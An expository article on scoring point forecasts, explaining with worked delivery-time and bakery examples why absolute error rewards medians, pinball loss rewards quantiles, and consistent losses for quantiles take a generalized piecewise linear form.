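# Absolute-error and pinball loss: how they score medians and quantiles, and why they are piecewise linear

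## Point forecasts, losses and the statistics they reward

A point forecast is a single number predicted for a quantity not yet known, such as tomorrow's highest temperature, next quarter's sales or the day a parcel will arrive. A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. Weather services publish both. Ziegel (2025), in *Point predictions and elicitability*, gives the example of a Swiss forecast for Anzère, which put the temperature at 19.5°C (a point forecast) and the chance of rain at 3% (a probabilistic forecast).

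A loss is a formula that turns the gap between a point forecast and the outcome into a penalty. Two familiar losses are the absolute error, which is the size of the gap, and the squared error, which is the gap squared. The choice between them matters because a forecaster who wants small absolute errors should often give a different number from one who wants small squared errors, even if the two agree about every probability.

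Suppose a delivery will take 2, 3, 4, 6 or 20 days, each with probability 1/5, and the customer wants a single estimate. The mean is (2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 20)/5 = 7 days, and the median, the middle value, is 4 days. Both are reasonable estimates, but the parcel never takes exactly 7 days and arrives sooner four times in five, while the median doesn't reflect how late the slowest delivery is.

The outcome, y, is the number that is observed, and the report, x, is the number the forecaster gives beforehand. The predictive distribution, F, is the forecaster's full set of probabilities for the outcome. F(x) is the probability that the outcome is at most x, so here F(4) = 3/5. A statistic is any feature of a distribution, such as its mean or median; much of the literature calls it a "functional" or "property". A loss is a function of report and outcome, with smaller values better, and many papers call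 it a "scoring function".

### Quantiles

The median is the quantile at level 1/2. For any level α between 0 and 1, an α-quantile is a value x with probability at most α strictly below it and probability at least α at or below it. In the delivery example, 4 is a median because the probability strictly below it is 2/5 and the probability at or below it is 3/5, and no other value qualifies.

The wording allows for ties, and the example has one at level 0.8, where every number from 6 to 20 days is a quantile. At 6, the probability strictly below is 3/5 and the probability at or below is 4/5, so 6 qualifies. At 20, these probabilities are 4/5 and 1, so 20 qualifies too. Every number in between also qualifies, because the forecaster puts no probability there. A small change of level removes the tie, so that the 0.79-quantile is only 6 and the 0.81-quantile is only 20.

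Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, take the smallest qualifying value, which would make the 0.8-quantile 6 days, whereas Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, keeps the whole set. The set suits a discussion of losses better, because pinball loss, the usual loss for quantiles, gives no reason to favour one end of the interval over the other.

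### Three losses

- Squared error is (x − y)².
- Absolute error is |x − y|.
- Pinball loss at level α is α(y − x) when the outcome is at or above the report, and (1 − α)(x − y) when the outcome is below it. Other names for it are check loss, tick loss and quantile loss.

For a fixed outcome, each loss can be plotted against the report. Squared error is a parabola with its lowest point at the outcome, so a miss of 10 days produces a hundred times the loss of a miss of 1 day. Absolute error is a symmetric V, so each extra day of error adds the same amount to the loss. Pinball loss at level α is a tilted V. Its left arm, where the report is too low, has steepness α, and its right arm has steepness 1 − α. At level 0.8, the loss is 0.8 per day when the report is too low and 0.2 per day when it is too high. At level 1/2, the two arms are equally steep and the loss is half the absolute error, so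 the same report is best under both.

A forecaster who doesn't know the outcome can't minimize the loss itself, but can calculate the expected loss of each possible report, which is the sum of the losses under each outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability. In practice, evaluators average losses over many forecasts. If the forecaster's probabilities are right, that average should be close to the average expected loss.

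In the delivery example's table, each row holds the losses for one outcome. The outcomes are equally likely, so the expected loss is the plain average of the column.

| Outcome (days) | Absolute error, report 4 | Absolute error, report 7 | Squared error, report 4 | Squared error, report 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 25 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
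| 20 | 16 | 13 | 256 | 169 |
| Expected loss | 4.2 | 5.2 | 53 | 44 |

The report of 4 has the lower expected loss under absolute error, but the report of 7 has the lower expected loss under squared error. The beliefs are identical in all four columns, so the reversal comes entirely from the loss. The last outcome accounts for most of the reversal. Moving the report from 4 to 7 brings it three days closer to 20, which reduces the absolute error by 3 but the squared error by 87.

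Gneiting (2011) explains in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* that the mean is the unique best report under squared error, any median is a best report under absolute error, and a quantile at the loss's level is a best report under pinball loss. That level reflects the relative penalties for guessing too low and too high.

Other losses have different best reports. Businesses often use the absolute percentage error, |x − y|/y, which penalizes a one-day miss more when the delivery was quick. In the delivery example, the best report under this loss is 3 days, lower than both the mean and the median. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, a 2022 commentary on forecasts for related quantities such as sales by shop and by region, gives a smoother example. For its skewed gamma distribution, the best report is 2 under squared error, about 1.68 under absolute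 error and about 0.69 under absolute percentage error.

This matters in practice because fields tend to use different losses. Gneiting counted the losses used in the 2008 volumes of several journals. In *Monthly Weather Review*, 58 of the 63 papers that summarized forecast performance by an average loss used squared error and 8 used absolute error (some used both). A 2007 survey of organizations, which he also cites, found that 44% used absolute percentage error, 36% absolute error and only 9% squared error. A meteorologist and a sales planner with the same beliefs about the same quantity could therefore report quite different numbers and each do well by the standards of their field.

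### Consistent losses and elicitable statistics

The link between a loss and its statistic has a name. A loss is consistent for a statistic if reporting that statistic always gives the lowest expected loss. Write L for the loss, T(F) for the set of values the statistic takes at the distribution F, and E for the expected value when the outcome Y has distribution F. Consistency then requires

E L(t, Y) ≤ E L(x, Y)

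for every distribution F under consideration, every t in T(F) and every report x. The loss is strictly consistent if, in addition, only members of T(F) reach the minimum. A statistic is elicitable if some strictly consistent loss exists for it.

The inequality has to hold for every distribution the forecaster might believe, because the person who picks the loss usually doesn't know those beliefs in advance. The table shows that 4 scores better than 7 under absolute error for one set of beliefs, but that alone would not make absolute error consistent for the median.

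Strictness matters because plain consistency is too easy to satisfy. A loss of zero for every report and outcome is consistent for the mean, the median and every other statistic, but it gives the forecaster no reason to report any of them. Strict consistency rules out such a loss but still allows ties when the statistic has more than one value. In the delivery example, the expected pinball loss at level 0.8 is 3.0 for a report of 4, falls to 2.6 at 6, stays there until 20, and reaches 2.8 at 21. The reports from 6 to 20 are exactly the 0.8-quantiles, so their tie doesn't violate strict consistency.

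Strictness can also depend on which distributions are allowed. Gneiting notes that squared error is strictly consistent for the mean among distributions with a finite second moment (a finite expected value of Y²), but only consistent among all distributions with a finite mean. If the tails are so heavy that the expected value of Y² is infinite, every report has infinite expected squared error, so the mean scores no better than any other report. This cannot happen with a delivery that takes at most 20 days, but it is a reason to be careful with quantities like insurance losses.

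Means, medians and quantiles are elicitable under mild conditions. Some widely used statistics are not, including expected shortfall, which is the average outcome in the worst tail of a distribution.

### Two ways to ask for a number

Ziegel points out that giving a "best prediction" is usually not a well-defined task. The delivery-time example shows why, since 3, 4 and 7 are each best under some commonly used loss.

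Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, studied an American survey whose participants give both point predictions and probabilities for output growth and inflation. In a passage that Gneiting quotes, they observe that people who request point predictions sometimes presume the answers are means, although the request doesn't define a "best" prediction. Some forecasters may report a mean, others a median or a mode (the most likely value), and others a quantile that suits their own asymmetric losses.

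Their findings fit this worry but don't quite prove it. Most point predictions lay close to the centre of the forecaster's own distribution, but they tended to be more optimistic about the economy than its mean, median or mode. The forecasters may have shaded their predictions deliberately, or they may have honestly reported some other quantile. Nobody had told them which statistic to report, so we can't tell from the data alone which they did.

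Asking forecasters which statistic they report helps a little. In a European Central Bank survey, most respondents said they base their point forecasts on the mean of their reported distribution, but a growing share named the median or the mode, or said the choice varies. Averaging these point forecasts mixes different statistics, and for a skewed quantity the result may not match any feature of anyone's beliefs.

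Gneiting argues that one of two ways to fix a request for a point forecast is to announce the loss beforehand. The forecaster then chooses the report with the lowest expected loss under their own distribution. Decision theorists call this report the Bayes act.

His simulation shows what goes wrong without the announcement. He generated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored three forecasters. The "statistician" knew how the values arose and reported the true mean each day, the "optimist" always reported 5, and the "pessimist" always reported 0.05. Under squared error the statistician came first, with an average loss of 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error the pessimist, who knew nothing, narrowly beat the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. The statistician lost because absolute error rewards reporting the median, and the distribution was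 so skewed that its median was less than half its mean. A fourth forecaster, who had the same knowledge as the statistician but reported the median when absolute error was the loss, averaged 0.86.

The other repair is to name the statistic and then score the reports with a loss that is consistent for it. This idea goes back to 1985, when the meteorologists Allan Murphy and Harald Daan assumed that forecasters receive a "directive" about how to arrive at their forecast. Their example was "forecast the expected (or mean) value of the variable", and they called squared error consistent with it because reporting the mean minimizes the expected penalty. Taggart and Loveday still use "directive" for a rule that turns a forecaster's probabilities into a forecast. Under a consistent loss, following the directive gives the forecaster the best expected score.

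The old problem returns when the loss doesn't match the named statistic. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, demonstrate this with waiting times much like the delivery. They simulated 10,000 products and had five imaginary forecasters predict how many months each product would last. Two of the forecasters, Hannah and Penny, knew everything about a product's life except its final stretch. Hannah had the right distribution for that stretch, with a mean of 1 month, while Penny wrongly believed the mean was half a month.

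| What they report | Loss | Hannah | Penny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Squared error | 0.987 | 1.229 |
| Mean | Absolute error | 0.729 | 0.706 |
| Median | Absolute error | 0.686 | 0.754 |

Hannah should win, and she does in both rows where the loss matches the statistic. She loses in the middle row because the best number to add under absolute error is the true median of the final stretch, about 0.69 months. Hannah adds 1, as instructed, while Penny mistakenly adds 0.5, which happens to be closer to 0.69. The difference is statistically significant with 10,000 products, so collecting more data would only have made an evaluator more confident in the wrong forecaster.

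Jolliffe, in *Playing the score*, was uneasy with Murphy and Daan's description of a loss as consistent with a directive, and suggested that one could just as well call the directive consistent with the loss. Mathematically he has a point, since Gneiting gives a theorem that a loss is consistent for a statistic exactly when the statistic is a best report under that loss.

In practice, it still matters whether the loss or the statistic comes first. Someone who faces a known cost for every early or late delivery already has a loss, which determines the statistic, whereas someone who wants a median for a published table can choose among many losses that are consistent for it. If the organizers of a forecasting competition plan to score entries by both absolute error and squared error, Gneiting recommends letting each entrant submit a separate number for each. In the delivery example, an entrant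 would submit 4 for absolute error and 7 for squared error.

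## Why the best report is a median or a quantile, and how costs set the level

Under absolute error, the best report in the delivery example is 4 days. We can see why by raising the report a little and adding up the changes in loss. The same calculation gives the best report under pinball loss at any level.

### The median

Suppose the forecaster raises the report from 3 days to 3.1. The error grows by 0.1 if the delivery takes 2 or 3 days, which has probability 2/5, and shrinks by 0.1 if it takes 4, 6 or 20 days, which has probability 3/5. The expected absolute error therefore falls by 0.02. Each further small increase also lowers the expected error until the report reaches 4. Beyond 4, at least three of the five outcomes lie below the report, so each increase raises the expected error.

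For a general distribution, raise the report from x to x + h, where h is small. The error grows by h if the outcome is at or below x, which has probability F(x), and shrinks by h if the outcome is above x, which has probability 1 − F(x). (Some outcomes may fall between x and x + h, but their effect becomes negligible next to h as h shrinks.) The expected change is

h F(x) − h (1 − F(x)) = h (2F(x) − 1).

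The slope of the expected absolute error is therefore 2F(x) − 1. It is negative where F(x) is below 1/2 and positive where F(x) is above it, so the expected error is lowest at the median.

The slope depends only on the probability on each side of the report, not on how far away the outcomes are. If the slowest delivery took 200 days instead of 20, the expected error from reporting 4 days would be far larger, but 4 would still be the best report.

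This argument goes back to a 1774 memoir by Pierre-Simon Laplace, which Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, calls arguably the most influential article on mathematical statistics before 1800. Laplace wanted to estimate the time of an astronomical event that several observers had timed differently. Gill (2021), in *Laplace’s “Memoire sur la Probabilite des Causes par le Evenemens.” (1774)*, explains that he considered two compromises between the observations: the instant that the true time is equally likely to fall before or after, and the instant that minimizes the expected absolute error. Laplace showed that they are the same.

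Laplace proved this in *Mémoire sur les probabilités* (1781) using the small shift described above. He drew a curve of probabilities for the true instant, chose a point h on the axis and moved it by a tiny amount δh. The expected error to the left of h grows by δh times the area under the curve on that side, and the expected error to the right shrinks by δh times the area on the right. At the minimum the two changes cancel, so h must cut the area in half.

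Laplace knew that choosing absolute error needed a defence, because one can define a compromise between observations in endlessly many ways. He argued that we should multiply each error by its probability, just as we multiply each gain by its probability when valuing a prospect in the theory of chances. That justifies taking an expected value, but not counting an error of two minutes exactly twice as much as an error of one. He also admitted that his method was hard to use, and suggested keeping it for delicate occasions such as a transit of Venus.

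### Any other quantile

Pinball loss changes only the weights. When the report rises by h, the loss grows by (1 − α)h if the outcome is at or below the report and falls by αh if the outcome is above it. The slope of the expected loss is

(1 − α) F(x) − α (1 − F(x)) = F(x) − α.

The expected loss falls while F(x) is below α and rises once F(x) exceeds α. At level 1/2, the slope is F(x) − 1/2, half the slope for absolute error, because the pinball loss at that level is half the absolute error.

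The table applies this to the delivery example. Its second column gives the value of F from each row's report up to the next, which is all you need to get from one row to the next.

| Report (days) | F from here to the next row | Expected loss, α = 0.5 | Expected loss, α = 0.75 | Expected loss, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.50 | 3.75 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2.20 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.10 | 2.85 | 3.00 |
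| 6 | 0.8 | 2.30 | 2.55 | 2.60 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 6.50 | 3.25 | 2.60 |

In the column for α = 0.75, the slope between 4 and 6 days is 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15 per day, so the expected loss falls from 2.85 to 2.55. Between 6 and 20 days the slope is 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05 per day, so the loss rises to 3.25, and the best report is 6 days.

Gneiting credits the general result to two books on decision theory, by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961 and by Thomas Ferguson in 1967. Statisticians mostly know it through *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978), which starts from the same minimization problem applied to data. If 2, 3, 4, 6 and 20 days were the times of five past deliveries instead of five equally likely outcomes, the same table would show the average loss of each report on those deliveries, and the report with the lowest average would be a quantile of the sample. Bassett and Koenker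 extended this from a single number to a linear formula with explanatory variables.

### Jumps and flat stretches

In the delivery example, F jumps from 0.6 to 0.8 at 6 days, so it never equals 0.75. The slope has no single value at 6 days, so we have to look at each side separately.

- Just to the left of x, the slope is the probability strictly below x, minus α.
- Just to the right of x, the slope is the probability at or below x, minus α.

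A report x has the lowest expected loss when the slope just to its left is zero or negative and the slope just to its right is zero or positive. This happens exactly when the probability strictly below x is at most α and the probability at or below x is at least α, which is the definition of an α-quantile. At 6 days with α = 0.75, the left slope is −0.15 and the right slope is 0.05, so 6 days is a 0.75-quantile.

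F never decreases as x grows, so the slope of the expected loss, F(x) − α, never decreases either. The expected loss is therefore convex, whatever the distribution. Once it starts to rise, it can't fall again, so it can't have a second, lower minimum somewhere else.

A flat stretch of F produces tied reports only if its height is exactly α, so all reports from 6 to 20 days tie at α = 0.8 but not at α = 0.75. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) describes the α-quantiles in general as a closed interval, whose two ends differ only when F is flat at height α. Ties also often occur for the median when there is an even number of equally likely outcomes. Without the 20-day delivery, the outcomes would be 2, 3, 4 and 6 days, and every report from 3 to 4 would have an expected absolute error of 1.25.

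### What a wrong report costs

Since the slope is F(z) − α at each point z, adding it up from the quantile q to some other report x gives the excess loss, meaning the expected loss of x minus the lowest expected loss possible:

excess loss of x = ∫ from q to x of (F(z) − α) dz.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Colorful Pinball*, use this formula to relate the loss of an estimated quantile to its coverage, the probability that the outcome is at or below the estimate. On a graph, the excess loss is the area between the curve F and a horizontal line at height α, from the true quantile to the report. For a report of 20 days at α = 0.75, this area is 14 days wide and 0.05 high, so the excess loss is 0.7, which matches the difference between 3.25 and 2.55 in the table.

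The areas on the two sides of the quantile can have very different shapes. A report of 4 days, which is two days below the quantile, has the same excess loss (0.3) as a report of 12 days, which is six days above it. These distances match the three-to-one ratio of the weights only by coincidence, because excess loss also depends on the shape of the distribution.

#### Moving further away never helps

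Above the quantile, F(z) − α is zero or positive, so the area never shrinks as the report moves up. It also never shrinks as the report moves down from the quantile. So of two reports on the same side of the quantile, the closer one has an expected loss no higher than the other's. Ehm and colleagues call this order sensitivity. It is stronger than consistency, which requires only that the quantile's expected loss be no higher than that of any other report.

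Order sensitivity applies only to reports on the same side of the quantile. At α = 0.75, a report of 11 days is five days above the quantile and has an excess loss of 0.25, while a report of 4 days is only two days below it but has an excess loss of 0.3. So an evaluator can't tell from the loss how far a report is from the quantile.

Still, the property can sometimes rank two bad forecasters without calculation. In an example from Ehm and colleagues, the outcome follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, and μ itself is drawn from a standard normal distribution for each case. One forecaster knows nothing about μ and always reports a median of 0. Another knows μ but gets its sign wrong and reports −μ. Since 0 always lies between −μ and the true median μ, the first forecaster's expected error is never higher than the second's, whatever the value of μ. Averaged over all cases,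 the absolute error is about 1.13 for the first forecaster and 1.78 for the second. Someone who reported μ correctly would average 0.80.

#### Small errors and the density

When the outcome has a density f (probability per unit of outcome) near the quantile, F climbs from α at a rate of f(q). The area for a report close to q is then roughly a triangle with base |x − q| and height f(q)|x − q|, so

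excess loss ≈ ½ f(q) (x − q)².

Chen and Li derive the same approximation with a Taylor expansion. The approximation explains why the expected pinball loss can have a smooth, rounded bottom even though the loss for a single outcome is a V with a sharp corner. Averaging many Vs whose corners lie at slightly different places rounds the bottom.

Suppose two couriers both have a 0.75-quantile of 6 days, but between 6 and 7 days the density is 0.2 per day for the first courier and 0.02 for the second. Reporting 7 instead of 6 raises the expected loss by 0.1 for the first courier and 0.01 for the second. The losses vary from delivery to delivery by a similar amount for both couriers, so an evaluator would need more than a hundred times as many deliveries to tell the two reports apart for the second. This problem is common for quantiles far out in a tail, where the density is low.

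*Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss* (Steinwart and Christmann, 2011) bounds the distance from the true quantile by a constant times a power of the excess loss. In the ordinary case of a positive density, the power is 1/2, so the excess loss must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound. If the density falls towards zero near the quantile, the power is smaller and a low excess loss gives a looser bound on the distance.

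A low loss does say something about coverage, even when the density is low. Chen and Li prove that if the density never exceeds some limit M, then

|F(x) − α| ≤ √(2M × excess loss).

The argument again uses the area of a triangle. The slope of F is at most M, so if F(x) differs from α by g, the report x must be at least g/M away from the quantile, and the area between F and α over that distance is at least g²/(2M). With M = 0.5 per day and an excess loss of 0.01, the coverage is off by at most 0.1. A report meant to be a 0.75-quantile would then be a quantile at some level between 0.65 and 0.85, though it could still be many days from the 0.75-quantile.

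Neither result applies at a jump. In the delivery example, 6 is the best report at α = 0.75 and has no excess loss, but the outcome is at or below 6 with probability 0.8, not 0.75. For small errors around 6, the excess loss grows in proportion to the error rather than its square, at 0.15 per day below 6 and 0.05 per day above it.

### Setting the level from costs

So far α has been given. Someone who faces real costs can work it out. Let c_u be the cost per unit when the report is too low and c_o the cost per unit when it is too high. Raising the report slightly adds c_o if the outcome is at or below it and saves c_u if the outcome is above it, so the expected cost has slope

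c_o F(x) − c_u (1 − F(x)) = (c_u + c_o) F(x) − c_u.

It changes sign where F(x) reaches

α = c_u / (c_u + c_o).

The cost is then the pinball loss at that level multiplied by the sum c_u + c_o. Only the ratio of the costs affects the best report, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Someone who can't put a price on either kind of error may still be able to say that one is three times as bad as the other, which is enough to set the level.

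Suppose a shop must promise a customer a delivery time. Each day the parcel is late costs the shop €3 in compensation, and each day it is early costs €1, because long promises put customers off. A promise is too low when the parcel is late, so c_u = 3, c_o = 1 and α = 0.75. The shop should promise the 0.75 quantile (6 days), at an expected cost of €10.20. The expected cost would be €10.40 for the mean (7 days), €11.40 for the median (4 days) and €13 for a cautious promise of 20 days.

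Ehm and colleagues find the same ratio in a bet that the outcome will exceed a threshold. If the bettor risks €1 to win €3, betting is worthwhile exactly when the 0.75-quantile is above the threshold.

### Ordering stock: the newsvendor problem

The best-known use of the cost ratio is the newsvendor problem, named after a newspaper seller who must order copies in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. Unsold copies lose most of their value by the end of the day.

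Suppose a bakery sells a special cake, and daily demand is 2, 3, 4, 6 or 20 cakes, each with probability 1/5. Each cake costs the bakery €4 and sells for €10, and the bakery sells leftovers for €2 each. Ordering one cake too few loses €6 of profit, so c_u = 6. Ordering one too many loses €2, so c_o = 2. The level is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75, so the bakery should order the 0.75-quantile, which is 6 cakes.

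We can check this cake by cake. The sixth cake sells only if demand is 6 or 20, which has probability 2/5. Its expected gain is 0.4 × €6 = €2.40 and its expected loss is 0.6 × €2 = €1.20, so it is worth ordering. The seventh cake sells only if demand is 20. Its expected gain is €1.20 and its expected loss is €1.60, so the bakery should stop at six. The expected profits agree:

| Cakes ordered | Expected sales | Expected leftovers | Expected profit |
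|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.4 | 0.6 | €19.20 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 1.8 | €21.60 |
| 7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | €21.20 |
| 20 | 7.0 | 13.0 | €16.00 |

A bakery that ordered the mean would lose 40 cents a day, which isn't much. Ordering the median would lose €2.40.

The calculation uses profits, while pinball loss measures costs, but both lead to the same order. With perfect foresight the bakery would earn €6 for every cake demanded, or €42 on an average day. Its actual expected profit is €42 minus 8 times the expected pinball loss, which for an order of 6 cakes is 42 − 8 × 2.55 = €21.60. The €42 depends only on demand, so the bakery can raise its expected profit only by lowering the expected pinball loss.

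In this example, the bakery often does not need to know its costs very precisely, because 6 is the best order for every level between 0.6 and 0.8. But suppose turning a customer away also loses the bakery some goodwill. If the bakery values that goodwill at €1 per cake, c_u is 7, the level is about 0.78 and the best order is still 6. At €3 per cake, c_u is 9, the level is about 0.82 and the best order rises to 20. The choice between these two very different orders therefore depends on the value of goodwill, which is the hardest quantity to estimate. With a smoother distribution of demand, the best order would change gradually, but the uncertainty about goodwill would remain.

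### When costs are not proportional to the error

The rule assumes that each unit of error in a given direction costs the same. This is often only roughly true, and sometimes false.

Risk is one reason. Suppose the bakery could get €2.50 for each leftover cake. Then c_o is 1.5, the level is exactly 0.8, and every order from 6 to 20 cakes has the same expected profit, €22.50. But with 6 cakes the bakery earns at least €6 on any day, whereas with 20 it loses €15 when demand is 2 and earns €120 when demand is 20. A bakery that must pay its rent every week would probably prefer 6, because doubling a loss more than doubles the harm to it. The ratio of prices then no longer gives the right order.

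The rule also fails when the penalty is fixed. Suppose the shop from the delivery example pays a flat €10 whenever a parcel is late and still loses €1 for each unnecessary day in the promise. The best promise is 6 days, at an expected cost of €3.80. If the slowest delivery speeds up from 20 days to 7, the best promise rises to 7 days, at an expected cost of €2.60, because covering that delivery now takes only one more day. A 0.75-quantile would have stayed at 6. For an outcome with a density, the best promise under such a penalty depends on the density at that point as well as on F, so the costs alone don't determine a quantile level.

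If the penalty grows with the square of the error, the best report is generally not a quantile. If the penalty is the same in both directions, the best report is the mean. If it is three times the squared error when the report is too low and just the squared error when the report is too high, the best report is an expectile, which balances the sizes of the errors on each side and not just their probabilities. In the delivery example, this report x solves 3(20 − x) = (x − 2) + (x − 3) + (x − 4) + (x − 6), which gives about 10.7 days. The 0.75-quantile, which is the best report when the same three-to-one ratio applies to absolute errors, is 6 days.

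A penalty per unit of error that depends on the outcome causes a different problem. Gneiting shows that under absolute percentage error, the best report is the median of a reweighted distribution, with each probability divided by its outcome. In the delivery example, the five weights become proportional to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/20, which add up to 1.3. The running total passes half of that, 0.65, at the second outcome, so the best report is only 3 days.

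The rule still holds for some costs that aren't proportional to the error. For example, if the cost is proportional to the gap between the logarithms of the report and the outcome, the slope argument works on the logarithmic scale, and the best report is still a quantile at the level c_u/(c_u + c_o). Gneiting describes the full family of losses with this property.

### Outcomes without a finite mean

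The expected pinball loss must be finite for there to be anything to minimize, and it is finite only if the outcome has a finite mean. Gneiting therefore states that pinball loss is strictly consistent for quantiles among distributions with a finite mean. This condition is weaker than the finite second moment that squared error requires, but it is still strange, since every distribution has quantiles.

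If a waiting time is always at least one day and exceeds t days with probability 1/t, half of all waits end within 2 days and three quarters within 4, so the median is 2 and the 0.75-quantile is 4. The mean is infinite because the probability of a long wait falls too slowly as t grows. Every report therefore has an infinite expected absolute error, and by that measure the median is no better than a report of a thousand days.

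The remedy is to subtract a term that depends only on the outcome. For absolute error, this means replacing |x − y| with |x − y| − |y|, a device that Gneiting credits to Johannes Kemperman in 1987. The subtracted term doesn't involve the report, so it doesn't change how reports compare where the original expectations were finite. The new expectation is always finite, because moving the report from 0 to x changes the absolute error by at most |x|. The difference |x − y| − |y| therefore lies between −|x| and |x|, however large y is.

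The slope is still 2F(x) − 1. For the waiting time above, it equals 1 − 2/x, so changing the report from 1 to x changes the adjusted expected loss by (x − 1) − 2 ln x. This change is lowest at the median, x = 2, where it is about −0.39. At x = 4 it is about 0.23, so the median scores better than a report of 4 by a finite margin.

The same method of subtracting the loss that a report of zero would have had works for pinball loss at any level. Leroux, Dombry and Sabourin (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs*, use it for forecasts that depend on other information, such as a river's flow predicted from measurements elsewhere. An earlier result of Steinwart and Christmann required the outcome to be bounded. Leroux and colleagues require only that the quantile, which varies with the information, has a finite average size.

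To compare two forecasters, we therefore look at the difference between their losses on each outcome. With waiting times like these, each forecaster's average loss would keep drifting upwards as longer waits turned up. Under absolute error, the difference on any one outcome can't exceed the gap between the two reports. If that gap stays bounded, the average difference over many independent waits settles down and shows which forecaster is doing better.

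## Why losses for quantiles are piecewise linear

Pinball loss consists of two straight lines that meet at the outcome. Some other losses for quantiles are curved. For example, a shop whose costs depend on the logarithm of the delivery time should still promise a quantile, but its loss is curved everywhere when plotted against the promised time. But every reasonably smooth loss for a quantile is pinball loss on a stretched or compressed axis, because a quantile depends on very little of the distribution.

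### Which side of the report the outcome falls on

Whether a report is an α-quantile depends only on how much probability lies on each side of it, while for the mean, how far away the outcomes are also matters.

An identification function puts this into a formula. It is a function V(x, y) of report and outcome whose expected value is zero exactly when the report equals the statistic. For the α-quantile, the usual choice is

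V(x, y) = 1(y ≤ x) − α,

where 1(y ≤ x) equals 1 if the outcome is at or below the report and 0 if it is above. V therefore has only two possible values, 1 − α and −α. Its expected value is F(x) − α, which is also the slope of the expected pinball loss.

For the mean, the usual choice is V(x, y) = x − y, whose value depends on the size of the error. With a report of 7 days in the delivery example, the five values are 5, 4, 3, 1 and −13, which add up to zero. The slowest delivery balances the other four because it is 13 days above the report. In the function for the quantile, an outcome far above the report counts as much as one just above it.

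Jumps in F complicate the definition slightly. For example, when α = 0.75, the expected value of V goes from negative to positive at 6 days without ever being zero. For distributions like this one, we have to look for the change of sign instead. This doesn't happen when the outcome has a density. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, point out that V always jumps as the report passes the outcome, but its expected value changes smoothly if F has a continuous derivative.

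A statistic has many identification functions. If we multiply V by a function h(x) that depends only on the report and is never zero, its expected value is still zero at the same reports. This is almost the only freedom we have in choosing a loss.

### Osband's principle

In a 1985 doctoral thesis on incentives for better cost forecasts, Kent Osband worked out how consistent losses relate to identification functions. He never published the thesis, but Gneiting describes the method and calls it Osband's principle. Write L′(x, y) for the slope of the loss as the report x changes while the outcome y stays fixed. The principle is that, for a smooth enough consistent loss,

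L′(x, y) = h(x) V(x, y)

for some function h of the report alone.

For quantiles, we can derive this from distributions with only two possible outcomes. Suppose a parcel takes a days with probability α and b days with probability 1 − α, where a is less than b. Every number from a to b is then an α-quantile. A consistent loss must give all of these reports the same expected loss, so the expected loss is flat between a and b:

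α L′(x, a) + (1 − α) L′(x, b) = 0.

Rearranging gives

L′(x, a)/(1 − α) = −L′(x, b)/α.

The left side doesn't involve b and the right side doesn't involve a. Now keep x and b where they are and move a to any other place below x. The right side stays the same, so the left side must too. The slope L′(x, a) is therefore the same for every outcome below the report. If we move b instead, we find that the slope is also the same for every outcome above the report. Call the common value of the two sides h(x). Then

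- L′(x, y) = (1 − α) h(x) when the outcome is below the report, and
- L′(x, y) = −α h(x) when the outcome is above the report.

These are the two values of V, each multiplied by h(x).

In the delivery example, raising a promise from 6 days to 6.1 must therefore add the same amount to the loss whether the parcel took 2 days or 4. The amount may be different for a promise of 10 days, because h can vary with the report, but it can't depend on how early the parcel was.

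The function h also can't be negative. Suppose we raise the probability of a from α to some larger p, which makes a the only α-quantile. Between a and b, the slope of the expected loss is now

p (1 − α) h(x) − (1 − p) α h(x) = (p − α) h(x).

If h were negative on some stretch, we could place a at the start of that stretch. A report slightly above a would then have a lower expected loss than a, so the loss would not be consistent.

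The same method works for other statistics. For the mean, we choose the two probabilities so that x is the mean of a and b, and we use V(x, y) = x − y. This gives the Bregman family, which includes squared error.

*Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) explains the principle in terms of data. Setting the average of V over a sample to zero and solving for the report estimates the statistic without a loss. For a 0.75-quantile, this means looking for a number with three quarters of past deliveries at or below it. Minimizing a strictly consistent loss gives the same equation, but with V multiplied by h(x).

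### The general form of a loss for quantiles

To get from the slope to the loss, let g be a function whose slope is h. Since h is never negative, g never decreases. Start at a report equal to the outcome, where the loss is zero, and add up the slopes. Moving up from y to x adds (1 − α)(g(x) − g(y)), and moving down from y to x adds α(g(y) − g(x)). A single formula covers both cases:

L(x, y) = (1(y ≤ x) − α)(g(x) − g(y)).

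Gneiting calls such a loss generalized piecewise linear, or GPL. It is the pinball loss between g(x) and g(y) instead of x and y. Choosing g(x) = x gives ordinary pinball loss, and choosing g(x) = ln x gives the loss for the shop with logarithmic costs.

Two researchers showed that no other form is possible. Thomson characterized the losses for quantiles in 1979. Saerens (2000), who wanted to know what a model learns to output when trained with a given loss, used the calculus of variations to find necessary and sufficient conditions for the output to approximate a conditional median or another quantile. Gneiting combines their results into one theorem. It covers losses that satisfy three conditions:

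- The loss is never negative, and it is zero when the report equals the outcome.
- The loss is continuous in the report.
- The slope L′(x, y) exists and is continuous in the report wherever the report differs from the outcome.

Among all distributions on a bounded range, such a loss is consistent for the α-quantile if and only if it is GPL with a nondecreasing g. If g is strictly increasing, the loss is strictly consistent among all distributions for which g(Y) has a finite expected value.

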